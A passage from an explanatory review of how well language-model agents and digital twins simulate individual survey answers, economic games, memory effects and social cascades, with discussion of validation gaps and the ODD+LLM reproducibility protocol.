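| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| *The same people, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

People changed about a fifth of their own survey answers within two weeks, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match all of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's own consistency

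Based on the averages in the table, the interview simulations' normalised score is 69.4 / 79.5, or about 87%. The 2024 version's well-known figure of 85% is normalised in the same way. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% isn't the share of answers the simulations got right, and compares it with about 70% for simulations based on demographics.

Normalising also makes weak predictions look fairly accurate. A program that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of answers, for a normalised score of about 75%. Improvement over this baseline is a more informative measure. The baseline is 20 percentage points below people's own consistency. Agents given demographics gain one of those points, agents given interviews gain ten, and agents given both interviews and survey answers gain between 13 and 14.

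Some of that gain comes from looking up answers in the interview transcript. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had more or less asked already. For the remaining questions, the person's answer is explicit in the transcript about 10% of the time, and either explicit or implied about 41% of the time. For example, one participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", so the model could infer that they had no supervisor at work.

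The interviews also seem to contain a lot of repetition. When the researchers randomly deleted four-fifths of each one, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it by less than one point, so the content of people's answers mattered far more than the wording.

In the economic games, the extra information didn't help. The errors were about as large as if the program had predicted the average choice for everyone. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases.

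### Nineteen studies of digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model prompted with a large amount of information about one person. The best-known public dataset for making twins is Twin-2K-500, which has answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and other subjects. In a first test, the twins' accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. This seems similar to Park and colleagues' result.

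Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. The accuracy of one answer was

accuracy = 1 − (difference between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

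If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. This is a generous measure, and even random answers score 0.629 on average:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers, without a model* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

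Giving the twins the hundreds of other answers as well as the demographics improved accuracy by 0.002, which could be chance, but clearly improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one. If they answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but their answers correctly show who feels less in control.

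The twins' answers also varied less from one another than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a company that used them instead of asking its customers would misjudge some customers more than others.

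### Why one study reports 85% and another 0.20

The two figures differ partly because 85% is an accuracy divided by people's own consistency, while 0.20 is a correlation. The correlations in the two studies also measure different things. Park and colleagues calculate one for each person, across that person's answers, and then average them. Peng and colleagues calculate one for each question, across all the people who answered it.

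Suppose a program predicts that three people all enjoy sunshine a lot, Mondays moderately and dental work very little. Across the questions, these predictions will probably correlate strongly with each person's real ratings, but they can't be used to tell which person dislikes Mondays most. This is why demographics alone can produce a Big Five correlation of 0.73 in Park and colleagues' table, even though the average error is no smaller than it would be from predicting the average score on each trait for everyone.

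Park and colleagues also report correlations across people for their GPT-4o simulations, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.68 for the Big Five traits but only from 0.03 to 0.12 for the economic games. The simulations therefore did better than the twins on personality and worse on the games when measured in the same way.

The results also depend on the questions. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes and circumstances likely to come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life, whereas Peng and colleagues presented new situations that the earlier questionnaires hadn't covered. They also tried an ordinary statistical method that learned from up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the twins' 0.20 is low partly because those 500 answers don't predict much about what people will do in a new situation, just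 as broad personality traits don't predict particular actions well.

A stronger model might still make better use of the answers. Most of Peng and colleagues' results come from GPT-4.1, although they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation with any setup was 0.232. Park and colleagues repeated one of the twin study's tests on their own survey, using Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given only demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time, so they resembled the real person more than the generic simulation.

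The type of question probably matters more, since Opus 5.5 predicted the games no better with the interviews than without them. Someone could check this by running Opus 5.5 on the 19 twin studies, whose data are public.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

The studies of twins and interviews test prediction, but they also provide some evidence about how answers are produced. People asked whether they have a supervisor think of their job, while the simulation infers the answer from clues in a transcript. Even if its answers were always correct, they would not show how people answer surveys.

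Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly even when their human counterparts didn't. In the economic games, simulated players stayed closer than real ones to the choices that earn the most money, and interviews didn't change this. When repeating a questionnaire, Claude Opus 5.5 was also far more consistent than people, although GPT-4o changed its answers about as often as they did.

Peng and colleagues tested the twins for the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the classic result from their training data. A researcher who ran only the classic experiment would have concluded that twins share this bias.

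Agents built from psychological theories have the same problem. Yan and colleagues' agents, which were based on the theory of planned behaviour, reproduced people's movements better with all their components than with some removed. But this tested only prediction, and people might have chosen the same journeys for reasons other than those in the theory.

### What a human-like memory would forget

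One way to test whether an agent's memory works like a person's is to check whether it makes the same errors. People who hear a list of words recall the first and last few best, but in Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, counting for 30 seconds before recall removed the advantage for the last few. Smallville's retrieval formula gives a definite prediction for this experiment, which can be worked out on paper.

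Suppose Greta hears fifteen words, the program stores each one as a memory, and her next prompt has room for five. If the words are equally important and relevant, they differ only in recency, so the program retrieves the last five. This reproduces people's good memory for the end of a list but not their good memory for the beginning.

Now suppose she has to wait before recalling them. A delay of d hours multiplies every word's recency by the same number, c = 0.995^d. If a word's recency was r, and the lowest and highest on the list were L and H, then its rescaled recency after the delay is

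(cr − cL) / (cH − cL) = (r − L) / (H − L)

The delay cancels out of the scores, so the program still retrieves the last five words. People would have lost their advantage on those words but kept it on the first few. If the program also stored the counting as a memory, the scores would change, but the last words would still rank above the first.

The formula comes closer to reproducing *interference*, in which learning similar things makes something harder to recall. Similar memories get similar relevance scores, and the prompt has limited space, so ten notes about other customers' leaking pipes could crowd out the one about Mr Doyle. This resembles human interference, but it happens because the program can copy only so much into the prompt, and a larger prompt would remove it.

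An experiment with a real agent would have to limit retrieval, because fifteen words fit easily into any current model's prompt and the model could otherwise recite the whole list. Models sometimes overlook the middle of a long prompt, which resembles people's better memory for beginnings and ends. To show that the cause is similar, a researcher would have to find that a delay affects only memory for the end. Even then, a model playing a participant in a memory experiment may reproduce the well-known curve because its training data described it, so the experiment would need conditions for which nobody has published results.

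### Centaur and prediction without components

A researcher who only wants to predict people's behavior can leave out the components and train the model on human choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a Llama model they trained further on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a prompt describing the experiment and what the participant has done so far. For people whose data it hadn't trained on, it predicted choices better than psychologists' own models did in almost every experiment.

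The usual criticism of this approach is that predicting behavior doesn't explain it. Broadbent's filter, right or wrong, gives a reason why people struggle to report digits in pairs. A network with billions of weights might predict the same difficulty more accurately, but we would then have to explain the network as well as the person. Cummins wanted an explanation to break an ability down into simpler ones, and Centaur's predictions don't do that by themselves.

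Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews and answers and tested it on other participants. In the economic games its error was 0.24, lower than that of any simulation in the table, because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. On the survey, a set of decision trees, a standard statistical tool, matched 72.6% of answers, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers, though few people would suggest that decision trees think like the participants.

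A good predictor can still help test a theory. If Centaur predicts people's choices much better than the theory does, the choices contain a pattern that the theory has missed. If neither does well, the behaviour may just be hard to predict. This is a tougher test of the third view of components than its supporters have mostly used, because it compares an agent built on Ajzen's theory with the best available predictor, not just with a version of the agent that lacks a part.

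Centaur's success also doesn't carry over to every task. When Peng and colleagues used it as the model behind their digital twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest this may be because of the older Llama model it is built on, the way they presented the questions, or the unfamiliar studies.

### Why realistic people can add up to an unrealistic street

Predicting a group is a different task from predicting its members. The public results of the 2022 General Social Survey matched Park and colleagues' participants as a group more closely than any of the simulations did. But the most common answer to each question in those results matched only 56.3% of individual participants' answers.

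*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests only the group standard and uses no interviews. The paper's model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time on the kinds of opinion survey it had trained on, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On new questions, about 4.7% of people would have had to change their answers for the real distribution to match the predicted one. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 when it was given a few examples.

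A simulated society is harder still, because its members react to one another. Suppose Greta's street has ten shops, and each owner will close early once a certain number of the others have. The first owner needs no others to close, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. On a wet afternoon the first owner closes, the second follows, and soon all ten shops are shut. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described cascades like this in 1978.

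A simulation of the ten owners could get their average threshold right but give them slightly too little variety. In Park and colleagues' study, simulated answers based on interviews and surveys had 87% of the spread of real people's answers. Shrinking the spread of the owners' thresholds to 87% around their average of 4.5 raises the lowest threshold from 0 to 4.5 − 0.87 × 4.5, or about 0.6. Every simulated owner then waits for someone else to close, so all ten shops stay open, whereas on the real street all ten close. This happens even though the simulated thresholds are off by only a third of a shop on average.

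I chose the numbers in this example to make the street fragile, and many social processes are less sensitive.

 But a researcher usually can't tell in advance which kind of process they are simulating.

Besides varying too little, simulated groups can have attitudes that follow political ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in simulations based on interviews and survey answers. A study of how a society becomes polarised that used such agents would start with a population that was already too polarised.

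The simulations also exaggerated the effects found in experiments. They ranked the five effects in nearly the right order, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the real one, even when the simulations drew on interviews and survey answers. Because the number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, a researcher who relied on that simulated effect would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

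Taillandier and colleagues call the general problem the *micro-to-macro validity gap*. Small faults in single answers can grow when agents interact, or agents that start out varied can drift towards one average personality. Adding more agents doesn't help if they share the same fault. The "fluency fallacy" in the paper's title is the temptation to trust a simulation because its agents talk well.

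They think language-model agents are most useful in games and training exercises, where the goal is plausible conversation. They also accept using agents to explore hypotheses, provided that the results hold up when the prompts are reworded and the model is changed. To explain a social process, they want the language model to be a limited part of a simulation with explicit rules. They consider precise forecasts unsupported. They seem right about this for a close election, but the European results suggest that rough forecasts of survey answers are already possible.

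Explicit rules carry their own risk, which Taillandier and colleagues call *physics washing*. For example, an excellent model of a simulated city's roads can make an untested model of its drivers look more credible than it is.

Researchers often skip the checks needed to validate simulations of this kind. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed 35 papers on such simulations in 2025 and found systematic gaps in validation.

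### Why a diagram isn't enough to repeat a study

People can check a simulation only if they can rebuild it. Greta's diagram shows three boxes and the text that passes between them. It doesn't show how many notes the program retrieves, what order they go in, or what happens if the model outputs "Greta can't decide". Two programmers could therefore follow the diagram and build shopkeepers who behave differently.

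Researchers who simulate societies with ordinary rules have had a standard way to describe their models since 2006, the ODD protocol. Its most important part sets out the rules or equations that govern each agent. A language-model agent has no such equations, because its behaviour depends on a prompt that the program assembles as it runs. Downes and colleagues therefore propose an extension, ODD+LLM, which adds five blocks to the description:

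- the agent's memories, actions and decision procedure, in the terms of Sumers and colleagues' CoALA framework
- its persona, including the exact wording
- every model involved, with its version and settings
- every place in the program that calls a model
- the checks on the results.

The protocol's main block covers model calls. For the call that produces the agent's behaviour, the researcher records 15 items, including the fixed text, the order of the parts, the rule for choosing memories, and how the program turns the model's answer into an action. The researcher puts any other calls in a short list and notes whether each is fully documented. Greta's program would have one full record, for her decision, and two entries in the list.

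To find out whether such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published experiment in which 24 agents play a naming game. The agents meet in pairs and each picks the letter M or Q. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't, and the whole group eventually settles on one letter. The researchers ran their best reconstruction 20 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then ran seven variants that each changed one detail.

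| Version | Runs that settled on M | Rounds until nearly all pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Best reconstruction | 35% | 16.1 |
| Six variants, such as a different memory format or order | 30% to 55% | 14.9 to 19.9 |
| Model answers as a player instead of an outside observer | 100% | 5.3 |

With only 20 runs each, the first six variants are indistinguishable from the reconstruction, but the last is clearly different. The original paper says that the model should predict a player's choice as an outside observer, but a programmer could easily miss this, since it is more natural to tell the model that it is playing. A diagram with a box labelled "choose a letter" would look the same under either instruction. Because Downes and colleagues used a different model from the original study, their result doesn't show that the original finding was fragile.

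In one experiment, Ye and colleagues changed only the layout of the personas, from prose to a list or a table. Cooperation between the agents changed by as much as 76 percentage points. With another model, DeepSeek-V3, the same change made a difference of about one point.

Downes and colleagues then examined 28 published simulations and asked whether someone could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked materials. None fully specified its main model call. On a scale from 0 to 2, the papers averaged 1.63 for describing the agent's architecture but only 0.37 for explaining how the program turns the model's output into an action, which would be an arrow in a box-and-arrow diagram. One person did the scoring, so the exact figures are provisional. Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether their protocol makes simulations easier to rebuild.

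Even with a complete record of the model and its settings, researchers may not be able to reproduce a result once a company changes or withdraws the model. When Park and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, the spread of answers from their demographic simulations fell from 94% of the spread among real people to 70%. With such a record, later researchers would at least know where to look for the cause.
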